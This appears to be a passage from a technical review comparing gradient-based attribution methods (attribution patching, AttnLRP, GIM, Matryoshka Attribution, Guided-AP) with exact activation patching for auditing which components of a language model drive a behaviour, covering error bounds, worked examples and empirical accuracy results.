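When two positions supply the same information, gⱼ = gₖ and their term vanishes. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, and the metric equals the head's output. Removing either of the first two positions shifts nearly all its weight to the other, so the output stays close to 1. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Yet the gradient for each of these two positions' scores is only 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005.

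GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, the setting Edin and colleagues use, the third position's weight rises from 0.01 to about 0.07, and the gradients for the first two scores more than triple. This is meant to estimate the effect of removing several positions together. Patching one position at a time would miss that effect, as the ordinary gradient does, so GIM's scores can differ from exact single-component effects without being wrong. Edin and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on the causal question. They also acknowledge that GIM's assumption that a perturbation affects all the interacting positions may be false.

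The three methods combine these changes as follows.

| Operation | Relevance patching | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | constant divisor | constant divisor | constant divisor |
| Softmax | constant attention weights | ordinary derivative | derivative at a higher temperature |
| Products in attention | credit goes to the values only | half to each factor | half the gradient |
| Products in feed-forward blocks | half to each factor | half to each factor | half the gradient |
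| Activation function | constant multiplier | constant multiplier | ordinary derivative |

Each neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to its input. In many language models, this function multiplies the input by a number that depends on the input. Treating that number as a constant passes the credit for the neuron's output to its input unchanged.

Relevance patching gives no credit through the attention weights. A head that matters only because it changes which positions a later head attends to would get a score of zero, which is a serious gap if the behaviour works that way. AttnLRP does give this credit, but it splits relevance equally between the two sides of each multiplication, so the scores depend on how the factors are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computed as (2 ×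 3) × 4, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. Computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24 under either grouping, and ordinary gradients don't depend on the grouping either.

In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two products in attention, so they can't be regrouped. Still, the example shows that equal splitting is a convention that the function itself doesn't determine. You et al. also found that treating attention weights as constant matched the effects of removing input words from BERT, an older language model, better than AttnLRP did.

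### Learned masks

All the gradient methods so far leave the model intact or blend its inputs, and then predict what an intervention would do. A learned mask carries out the intervention and uses gradients to decide which components to intervene on. Each component gets a mask weight α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

α × (its own output) + (1 − α) × (its replacement value).

At α = 1 the component is intact, and at α = 0 it is fully replaced. Values in between have no direct meaning for an audit, but they make the metric a smooth function of the mask, so a backward pass can compute how sensitive the metric is to each α. Gradient descent then adjusts all the mask weights together.

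COAR also ablates many components at once, but each run gives only one number, while a backward pass through a masked model gives a derivative for every component. Because the other components are already partly ablated, these derivatives also reflect some interactions that a sweep of the intact model misses.

Older methods penalise the number of components kept, because otherwise the mask could keep them all. A simple version, which Arora and colleagues use for comparison, turns learned scores into mask weights with an S-shaped function. The function becomes steeper during training, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. Edge Pruning, a more elaborate method, adds random noise to the mask and penalises departures from a target size. Both methods need careful tuning and produce a mask for one size at a time, so an auditor who wants to compare the best 10 components with the best 100 has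 to train a separate mask for each.

The penalty can also make the mask miss redundant components. If either head A or head B is enough for the behaviour, keeping both incurs a larger penalty than keeping one, so the mask tends to drop one of them, as ACDC did.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues remove the size penalty and learn a single ranking that covers every size. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since the best 10 components are always among the best 100. The method has six steps:

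1. Give each of the N components a score of zero.
2. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, and draw a pair of prompts.
3. Convert the scores to mask weights αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is component i's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Choose the constant c so that the mask weights add up to k.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, blending each component's output with its value on the second prompt.
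5. Compute a loss that is low when the model still gives the first prompt's answer.
6. Use a backward pass to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every score, adjust the scores to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is a soft version of keeping the top k components. If four components have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, their mask weights are about 0.88, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.12 for k = 2, and about 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03 for k = 1. A higher score always means a higher mask weight, and a larger k raises every weight. After training, the auditor uses only the order of the scores, keeping the top k components fully intact and patching the rest.

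Each step takes about as much compute as attribution patching on one pair of prompts. Arora and colleagues ranked heads and feed-forward blocks using 500 steps, which is equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes. Patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small individually on 500 pairs would take 73,000 forward passes.

The final scores rank the components but don't measure the size of their effects. Adding the same constant to every score changes c but not the mask, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a head moves the metric by 2. The ranking also depends on the loss. On tasks like the name task, Arora and colleagues train the mask to maximise the logit difference, which puts heads that work against the right answer at the bottom of the list. An auditor looking for heads that restrain a harmful behaviour would need to check the bottom of the list too.

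Arora and colleagues prove that the first update is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start, all the scores are zero, so every component has the same mask weight, t = k/N. Let Gᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to component i's mask weight at that point. By the chain rule, this is a gradient times the difference between the component's own output and its replacement, the same kind of product as in attribution patching. The derivative with respect to the component's *score* is

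t(1 − t) × [Gᵢ(t) − average G(t)].

The factor t(1 − t) is the slope of σ. The average appears because the mask weights must still add up to k, so raising one component's weight lowers the others'. With a random budget, t is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected derivative is approximately

∫₀¹ t(1 − t) × [Gᵢ(t) − average G(t)] dt.

Without the factor t(1 − t), the integral of Gᵢ(t) would be component i's integrated-gradients score for a path on which all the components go from patched to intact together. The first update multiplies the expected derivative by a negative constant, so a component's score rises if restoring it lowers the loss by more than the average. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking, but the factor t(1 − t) can, because it weights a point halfway along the path nearly three times as much as a point one tenth of the way along. Drawing the budgets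 from a different distribution removes the factor and recovers evenly weighted integrated gradients, up to an error that shrinks as N grows.

The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mostly train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of that score's gradients. With Adam's usual settings, the first update keeps only the sign of each derivative, so it no longer matches integrated gradients. Even with plain gradient descent, the equivalence holds only for the first step. Once the scores differ, later gradients come from a model in which some components are patched more heavily than others, so the method can respond to combinations off the original path.

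The weight version blends two sets of weights, rather than activations, as θ + α(θ′ − θ). The metric's derivative with respect to α is the gradient times the parameter change, as in the estimate for weights above. Arora and colleagues combine this version with reinforcement learning so that the metric can be a rating of the model's written answers. At each step, the partly blended model writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model rates them. The update adjusts the mask to make answers with above-average ratings more likely. This requires gradients of the answers' probabilities, but not of the ratings. A gradient method can therefore use a metric such as the share of answers that a judge considers harmful, though it has to generate many answers.

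## What the mathematics says about when the two agree

### The error in a gradient estimate

The error in an attribution-patching estimate is the sum of the higher-order terms it leaves out, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split into two parts. Write δ for the change a′ − a, and H for the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. Then

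exact effect = g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ + remainder.

The term g · δ is the gradient estimate, and ½ δ · Hδ is the curvature term. For a component that outputs a single number, the curvature term is half the second derivative times δ².

Take the earlier example of a head that outputs (2, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 2) on the second, with an estimated effect of −1. Suppose the second derivative is 0.1 for the first number and 0.2 for the second, and the mixed derivative is 0.05. The change is (−2, 1), so the curvature term is

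½ × [0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 × (−2)] = 0.2,

which moves the estimate from −1 to −0.8.

Halving δ halves the gradient estimate but divides the curvature term by four, so the relative error also halves. This is one reason Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers. They also mention two choices that remove some curvature. One is to measure a logit difference, which is linear in the final logits, instead of a log probability, which isn't. The other is to score a neuron by its value after the activation function instead of before it. This leaves the exact effect unchanged, but the gradient no longer has to approximate the activation function.

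Most of the path from a component to the output still lies in later layers, and these add curvature of their own. If a neuron's input z passes through an activation function f, and the rest of the network turns f(z) into the metric M, the chain rule gives

second derivative with respect to z = M″ × (f′)² + M′ × f″.

Only the last term involves the curvature of f. The other term comes from the network downstream. In the models Zhang and Wang measured, the curvature of f barely helped predict the total.

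The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L is an upper bound on how fast the second derivatives vary between the two values. Halving the change divides this bound by eight. The bound requires the metric to be smooth between the two values. Softmax and the activation functions in most current models are smooth, but L can still be large.

For example, Kramár and colleagues point out that if a patch changes only one key, the attention weight on that position is an S-shaped function, σ, of its attention score. Suppose the patch lowers the score from 10 to 0, measured relative to the other positions. The weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the curve is almost flat at the starting point. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.00045 and the curvature term adds 0.0023, which together make up about half of one percent of the true change. The rest is in the remainder,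 because the curve bends mostly too far from the starting point for the derivatives there to reflect it.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then using the gradient for the rest of the computation. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

They also describe a failure that a small error can cause. A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 10% error in the indirect effect makes it −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one later layer set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that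 carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, however many components the auditor scores.

Zhang and Wang propose a more general warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. This ratio is 0.2 for the head above. It is 5 for the saturated attention weight, which correctly indicates that the gradient estimate is unreliable, even though adding the curvature term would barely improve it. But computing the curvature term takes an extra backward pass for each component. Patching the component takes one forward pass, about half as much compute, and gives the exact effect. The expansion is therefore more useful for understanding where gradient estimates are inaccurate than for correcting them individually.

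### Four small functions

The expansion describes one component at a time, and the small functions in the table below show what it leaves out. The replacement value is always 0. Each score is the *fall* in y that the method attributes to the replacement, so a positive score marks an input as raising y. Where a function has two inputs, each gets the score shown.

| Function | Actual values | Gradient times change | Single ablation | Integrated gradients |
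|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, a) | a = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = max(0, a − 0.9) | a = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| y = min(1, a + b) | a = b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = ab | a = b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues used the function min(1, a) as an example of saturation to motivate integrated gradients. A year earlier, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had criticised methods that rely on the local gradient for the same problem.

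With max(0, a − 0.9), the gradient estimate errs in the opposite direction. The slope at a = 1 is 1, and the estimate applies that slope down to a = 0, but the function is flat below 0.9, so the estimate is ten times too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes errors of this kind as giving importance to a bias, which here is the constant −0.9. Its method, DeepLIFT, passes back the ratio of the change in output to the change in input instead of the slope. That ratio is 0.1 here and ½ for min(1, a), so DeepLIFT gives the correct result for both functions.

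Neither function has any curvature at its starting point, so a second-order correction wouldn't change either estimate. For max(0, a − 0.9), the warning ratio is zero, which should indicate an accurate estimate, but the estimate is badly wrong. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's bound, which excludes functions with corners. Many sparse autoencoders compute their features with a function of this shape, zero up to a threshold and a straight line above it, so an auditor who traces effects through those features can't rely on the bound.

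Integrated gradients matches single ablation on both of these functions. It always does when only one input moves, because the average slope along a path, multiplied by the distance, is the total change. An auditor can therefore use gradients to calculate the exact effect of ablating one component, by averaging them along that component's path while leaving the others intact. Doing this separately for every component would take more compute than ablating each one.

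The functions with two inputs are more troubling because the gradient and single ablation agree perfectly on them. They describe the two heads A and B from earlier. Either head is enough for min(1, a + b), a redundancy that self-repair can produce in real models, while ab needs both. An auditor who checked a gradient ranking against single ablations would find no error in either case. Agreement between the two methods shows only that the metric is close to linear in each component while all the others stay intact.

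The missing quantity is an interaction:

fall from replacing both = fall from a alone + fall from b alone + interaction.

The interaction is +1 for min(1, a + b) and −1 for ab. Integrated gradients gives each input half of the interaction, so its scores add up correctly for both functions.

Interactions too small to notice individually can still matter when an auditor removes many components. Suppose ablating any one of 100 components lowers the metric by 0.01, and each pair has an interaction of 0.001. The single effects add up to 1, but the 4,950 pairwise interactions add up to 4.95. Even if every individual score is correct, their sum leaves out most of the effect of removing the whole group. Zhang and Wang note that such interactions affect any measurement on a whole circuit but not a ranking by single effects.

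### What a fuller account would take

One backward pass estimates the individual effects of all N components, while measuring them exactly takes N interventions. Ablating every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 more. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account needs an intervention on every subset, or 2^N passes, because components can also interact in larger groups.

An auditor could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but its 36,864 neurons form about 679 million pairs. Testing every subset is feasible only for a short list of components, because 20 components have about a million subsets and each further component doubles the number.

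Gradients don't remove this obstacle. A backward pass gives N numbers, while the metric can take a different value for each of 2^N subsets. N scores can't represent all of those values unless the components combine in some simple way, so the large advantage of gradients in computing single effects doesn't extend to combinations. An auditor can use gradients to choose a short list of components and then test combinations within it, but the list may omit components that matter together. In min(1, a + b), for example, both inputs have a gradient of zero, so neither would make the list.

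### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

When a gradient is spread over many components, an auditor saves no computation by estimating the whole gradient from random joint perturbations instead of using a backward pass, even though a single forward pass can change every component at once.

Let dᵢ be the attribution-patching estimate for component i, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the component moves towards its replacement value. The auditor tosses a coin for every component. On heads, zᵢ = 1 and the component moves a small fraction ε of the way towards its replacement. On tails, zᵢ = −1 and it moves the same distance the other way. The auditor runs the model like this, runs it again with every move reversed, and divides the difference between the two metrics by 2ε. If ε is small, the result is close to

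S = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N.

To estimate dᵢ, multiply S by zᵢ. Since zᵢ² = 1,

zᵢS = dᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdⱼ,

where the sum runs over every other component j. Each product zᵢzⱼ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is right on average. In any single sample, though, the sum contains the effects of all the other components with random signs. Its variance is

Σ dⱼ² = ‖d‖² − dᵢ²,

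where ‖d‖, the norm of the gradient, is the square root of the sum of all N squared effects. Unless component i dominates, the typical error in its score is therefore about as large as the norm of the *whole* gradient.

Averaging K samples divides this error by √K. The squared errors over all N components add up to (N − 1)‖d‖²/K, so when K is about N, the total error is still about as large as the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of that size takes 100 times as many samples.

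Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons had an effect of 0.01. The norm would be 0.01 × √36,864 = 1.92, so a score from one sample would have an error 192 times the neuron's effect. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 36,864 samples, or about 74,000 forward passes. Patching the neurons one by one would take half as many passes and give exact effects.

With N suitable measurements, the auditor could reduce the noise by treating the equations for S as a linear system and solving it for every dᵢ. But with fewer than N measurements, infinitely many sets of effects fit the results equally well. The averaging method therefore needs about N measurements because each measurement of the metric supplies one number and the gradient has N unknowns, not because the method is flawed.

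### When sparsity helps

The auditor can do better if most of the effects are close to zero. Suppose only 10 of the 36,864 neurons matter, each with an effect of size 1. The norm is now √10, and with 1,000 samples the typical error is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. Even among 36,864 random errors of this size, one larger than 0.5 is unlikely. So after 2,000 forward passes, instead of nearly 37,000, the important neurons should score above 0.5 in absolute value and the others below it. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of important neurons, but only with the logarithm of the total number of neurons.

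"Close to zero" is a strict condition when there are so many neurons. If each of the remaining 36,854 had an effect of 0.05, their squares would add up to 92, compared with 10 for the important neurons, and the auditor would need about ten times as many samples to reach the same precision. An auditor usually won't know beforehand whether a harmful behaviour depends on ten neurons or ten thousand.

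Small perturbations also reproduce the gradient's mistakes. For y = min(1, a) at a = 2, they show no effect because moving a slightly doesn't change y. Subsampling avoids this problem by fully patching each random group of components. If the components' effects are additive, each score has a typical error of ‖e‖/√K after K runs, where e is the list of exact effects. This is the same law as before, and it holds whatever the probability p that a given component is in the group. Full-size patches therefore remove the gradient's bias, but the error still depends on sparsity.

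If components interact, p does matter. Kramár and colleagues prove that, with interactions only between pairs, the expected score is

effect of the component alone + p × (sum of its interactions with all the others).

At p = 0.025, each input of min(1, a + b) gets 0.025 and each input of ab gets 0.975, close to their single-ablation scores of 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, all four inputs get 0.5, the same as their integrated-gradients scores. A low p therefore keeps the scores close to single ablations, while p = 0.5 splits each interaction equally between the two components.

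An auditor can also use random groups to check a gradient ranking for omissions. In a procedure from Kramár and colleagues, the auditor first patches the components with the largest gradient estimates one by one, then patches random groups of the rest. A statistical test on the group results gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still undiscovered. Excluding the large effects from the groups reduces ‖e‖, so the group results are less noisy and the limit tightens faster.

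This check works well for a single large effect that the gradient missed, such as one hidden by a saturated attention weight. It is weaker for redundant pairs, because it is designed to bound single effects and rarely tests both members of a pair together. If each component has a 2.5% chance of being in a group, a given pair appears together in only one group in 1,600.

### The impossibility theorem

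Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on methods from both families. Their theorem is about scores for a model's input features, and it applies to any method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the whole change in output between the baseline (the replacement value) and the actual input.
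- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

The model must also belong to a rich enough class of functions. Piecewise linear functions with many pieces are enough, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Under the theorem, a complete and linear method can then do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values for input features, are both complete and linear.

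An example with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be a = 0 and the actual value a = 1. One model computes y = a. Another rises with slope 2 until a = 0.75, where y = 1.5, and then falls with slope −2, reaching y = 1 at a = 1. Both models go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the actual value, so a complete method must give a score of 1 in both cases. Yet a slight increase in a above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, a difference the score does not reflect. The construction works because the function's slope can change between the baseline and the region of interest, and richer model classes allow the same construction with many features.

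The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, it is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second, which correctly gives the effect of a small increase in a. For the second model, however, multiplying −2 by the change in a predicts that removing a, by setting it to 0, would raise y by 2, when in fact y falls by 1. Single ablation correctly measures the effect of removal but gives no information about small changes, since it scores both models 1.

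The theorem does not favour perturbation over gradients. It can be applied to internal components by treating each component's mask weight as a feature, with 1 for intact and 0 for replaced. Shapley values are then complete and linear, even though Ghorbani and Zou compute them from ablations alone, so the theorem covers them too. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that models exist on which these scores are uninformative, but not how often trained language models resemble them.

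Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first, because running the model repeatedly can then answer it better than many general-purpose attribution methods. Checking whether the model still gives a harmful answer with one head removed takes one extra forward pass per prompt. Testing combinations takes many more passes, and the number grows at the rates described above.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that scores for individual features cannot correctly represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features can. For the two-input functions in the table, the pair (a, b) would get a score of 1 for both min(1, a + b) and ab, which is the true effect of replacing both inputs. The auditor still has to find the right groups among the 2^N possible ones.

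A trained mask searches for such a group directly, and Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their version, Matryoshka Attribution. Its scores are not complete, since only their differences matter and their sum is arbitrary. Under plain gradient descent, the sum stays at zero whatever the total change in the metric. The scores are not linear either. With only one component, the budget would fix its mask weight regardless of its score, so the score would stay at zero. If the scores were linear, every component would therefore score zero in any model where the components' effects add up.

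This argument is correct, but breaking the theorem's conditions is easy and proves little by itself. Subtracting the average from a set of integrated-gradients scores also makes them incomplete, but leaves the ranking and any mistakes in it unchanged. Arora and colleagues put more weight on another reason, that their method optimises the task itself, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is an advantage if the auditor wants to know which components are enough to preserve a behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the best set, and it doesn't answer other questions, such as whether turning one of those components up slightly would make a harmful answer more likely.

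## Gradient estimates checked against exact interventions

Mathematical analysis can explain how a gradient estimate goes wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained models. The usual experiment is to estimate a component's effect by attribution patching, then patch the component and compare the estimate with the measured effect. Attribution patching approximates the result of patching, so the comparison measures the approximation's error, although patching is itself an imperfect standard because later components may compensate for the one replaced.

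### A weak correlation and a good ranking

In an early comparison, Syed and colleagues scored the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation, both by attribution patching and by patching each connection. The gradient scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Yet on two of three tasks, ranking connections by gradient score was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, and it used far less compute.

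These results are compatible because recovering a circuit only requires its connections to rank above the others. A connection with an exact effect of 0.5 and an estimate of 2 lowers the correlation but still correctly ranks near the top. On the name task, only six connections outside the circuit found by hand had gradient scores beyond ±0.25.

The two results also use different standards. ACDC deletes connections greedily as it goes, so it doesn't rank them by their exact effects in the intact model, and a circuit found by hand isn't a list of the largest exact effects either. Syed and colleagues tested a ranking by exact effects only on the documentation task, because it took too much compute on GPT-2 small. Their result therefore shows that gradient estimates can compete with a greedy search, but not that they are better than the exact effects they approximate.

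Syed and colleagues also concluded from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects, but the slope doesn't show this. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation here was √0.27, or 0.52. The exact and estimated scores therefore had about the same spread, and the weak correlation alone accounts for the shallow slope. Attribution patching did overestimate the effects of a few outlying connections. When Syed and colleagues moved these connections gradually towards their replacement values, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, while the gradient estimate extrapolated the initial rate of change.

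Running ACDC on only the connections kept after the gradient ranking improved the match with the hand-found circuit. Many later studies also use gradients to make a shortlist and exact interventions to check it.

### Finding the components with the largest effects

An auditor who will patch every component on the shortlist can tolerate overestimates, because patching exposes them. Underestimates are a more serious problem, because a component with a large exact effect may never reach the shortlist if its estimate is small.

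Kramár and colleagues designed their measure of compute to account for this problem. They counted the compute needed to rank the components, plus one forward pass for each component patched in ranked order until they had found all K components with the largest exact effects. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and scored either neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, separately at each position.

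Attribution patching found the largest effects with less compute than any of the forward-only methods tested, which included patching in random order, searching block by block, and subsampling. Those methods could find the same components without gradients, but they needed more passes.

The components that attribution patching missed mostly fitted the two explanations described earlier, saturated attention and cancelling paths. On a prompt about Barcelona's country, many of the missed components in Pythia-12B were queries and keys that changed an attention weight considerably when patched. Recomputing the exact attention weights fixed most of these cases. GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons. Two of them had direct effects on the output 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so their indirect effects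 must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

The misses were a small minority of the important components, and finding 90% of these components took much less work than finding all of them. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the need for GradDrop. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and recomputing attention. For many pairs, they recommend recomputing attention alone when scoring heads, and plain attribution patching when scoring neurons.

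These results might have depended on carefully matched prompts, so the researchers also paired two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse there. The researchers judged the estimates by rank and did not report how close the estimated sizes were to the exact ones.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with exact patching in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion weights. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of component. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream at one position. For neurons, it was 35.2% when they patched the value before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched it after.

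Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from the rest of the network rather than the component's own nonlinearity. They found that the curvature of the whole path from neuron to metric was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

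But this comparison leaves out M′, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric. In the chain rule given earlier, the activation function contributes M′ × f″ to the total curvature. Zhang and Wang used f″ alone, which measures how the neuron's output bends and isn't in the same units as the metric. Their results for neurons suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same before and after that function, but the gradient estimate's error was about eight times larger before it than after.

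Zhang and Wang also looked at the five attention heads with the largest exact effects on each task. The table gives the average error for these heads, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, and shows two corrections they tested.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
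| Llama-3.1-8B, later years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The one-step correction adds the curvature term to the gradient estimate, as in the earlier example where −1 became −0.8. The five-step version moves the component to its replacement value in five equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each one. In theory, K steps divide the bound on the remaining error by K², so five steps divide it by 25.

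In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error on the name task but only 8% on factual prompts. In Pythia-410M, one step greatly increased the error, because patching changed the heads so much that the curvature at the starting point was a poor guide to the rest of the path.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, and the resulting estimate must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was still 18.5% after 35 steps, about the same as with the five-step correction. Unless the metric changes extremely sharply somewhere along the path, some of this error probably comes from a mismatch between the estimates and the reference measurements.

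Gradient estimates were much more accurate for learned features. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders to split the running sum at two layers of GPT-2 small into latents. At each layer, about 2,500 latents had measurable effects on the name task. The gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. Zhang and Wang patched the latents of one layer at a time and didn't trace effects through a second autoencoder, whose thresholds could make the estimates less accurate.

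### Detecting unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the warning ratio described earlier, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Many of the mistakes involved components that barely changed or had tiny effects. Among components outside the lowest quarter on either measure, a badly estimated component had a higher score than a well-estimated one more than 97% of the time.

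Such an error could cause an audit to miss an important attention head. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated words, which helps the model identify which name has already appeared. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so an auditor who patched only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Patching the top 30 heads would also have found it and given its exact effect.

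Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component and correcting only those with high scores. They report that this gives 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute on the name task in GPT-2 small. However, computing the score already requires the curvature term, and adding that term to the estimate is the whole one-step correction. The score can therefore save compute only if it is used to select components for a correction that takes more compute, such as the five-step correction.

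Exact patching is usually a better next step. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed exact patching and a four-step correction on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons took about 132 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, and left no approximation error. Exact measurements are fast partly because a computer can run many of them in parallel. On another model, one curvature calculation took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

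Zhang and Wang also describe extracting the curvature terms for all components from one joint calculation, which would be much faster. But because this changes all the components together, the result also includes the interactions between them. In Qwen3-8B, when the calculation covered all 1,152 heads, the combined interactions were typically about 77 times as large as a head's own curvature. A joint calculation may therefore provide little information about any one head.

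### Using a few exact measurements to correct the rest

If exact measurements are faster than curvature corrections, an auditor might use a small number of them to correct the estimates for components that nobody has patched. This works if different components have similar errors. Zhang and colleagues developed a method, Guided-AP, that relies on such similarities. For a single prompt, it works on one layer at a time:

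1. Estimate the effect of every neuron by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight random neurons from each group.
3. Subtract each of these 64 estimates from the exact effect, and take the median of the differences.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among those not yet measured.
5. Use the exact effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median difference to every other estimate.

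Suppose that the exact effects of five sampled neurons exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Adding the median difference, 0.03, would bring most other estimates closer to their exact effects, while adding the mean, 0.124, would make most of them worse. The choice matters because attribution errors tend to include a few very large ones. In a trial on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

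Guided-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. These reductions are relative to a strong alternative that used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the others uncorrected. In Qwen3-32B, where the 256 measurements covered only 1% of the neurons in a layer, the reduction was 14 to 18%. Guided-AP needs a random sample to estimate the shift. Using the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings, because their errors weren't typical.

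These percentages describe improvements to estimates that were already accurate. Before any correction, the errors in Gemma-2-9B added up to 1.4–1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7–1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the alternative found nearly all of the ten largest effects. An auditor looking for the most important neurons would therefore gain little from the correction, which mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects.

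Zhang and colleagues also found that attribution patching tends to make similar errors for the same head on different prompts. They took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, calculated the average error for each measured head, and used it to correct the estimate of that head's average effect over 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. The calibration measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads.

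The same correction had no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement, and on the name task it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason for the increase is that, on each prompt, the researchers measured heads chosen by the size of their estimates, so a head's measured errors may not have represented its errors on other prompts.

Even where the method worked, it needed 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used. For an audit with 100 prompts, patching the components with the largest estimates was better in every setting. An auditor investigating a rare failure may have far fewer prompts.

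Gradient estimates were still useful when exact measurements were available. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the 1,600 exact effects directly instead of using them to correct gradient estimates, the error was 6 to 15 times larger. Gradient estimates cover every new prompt, while the exact measurements cover only a few heads on each calibration prompt. This supports using the two together, at least when an auditor needs averages over many prompts.

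### Variation between prompts and settings

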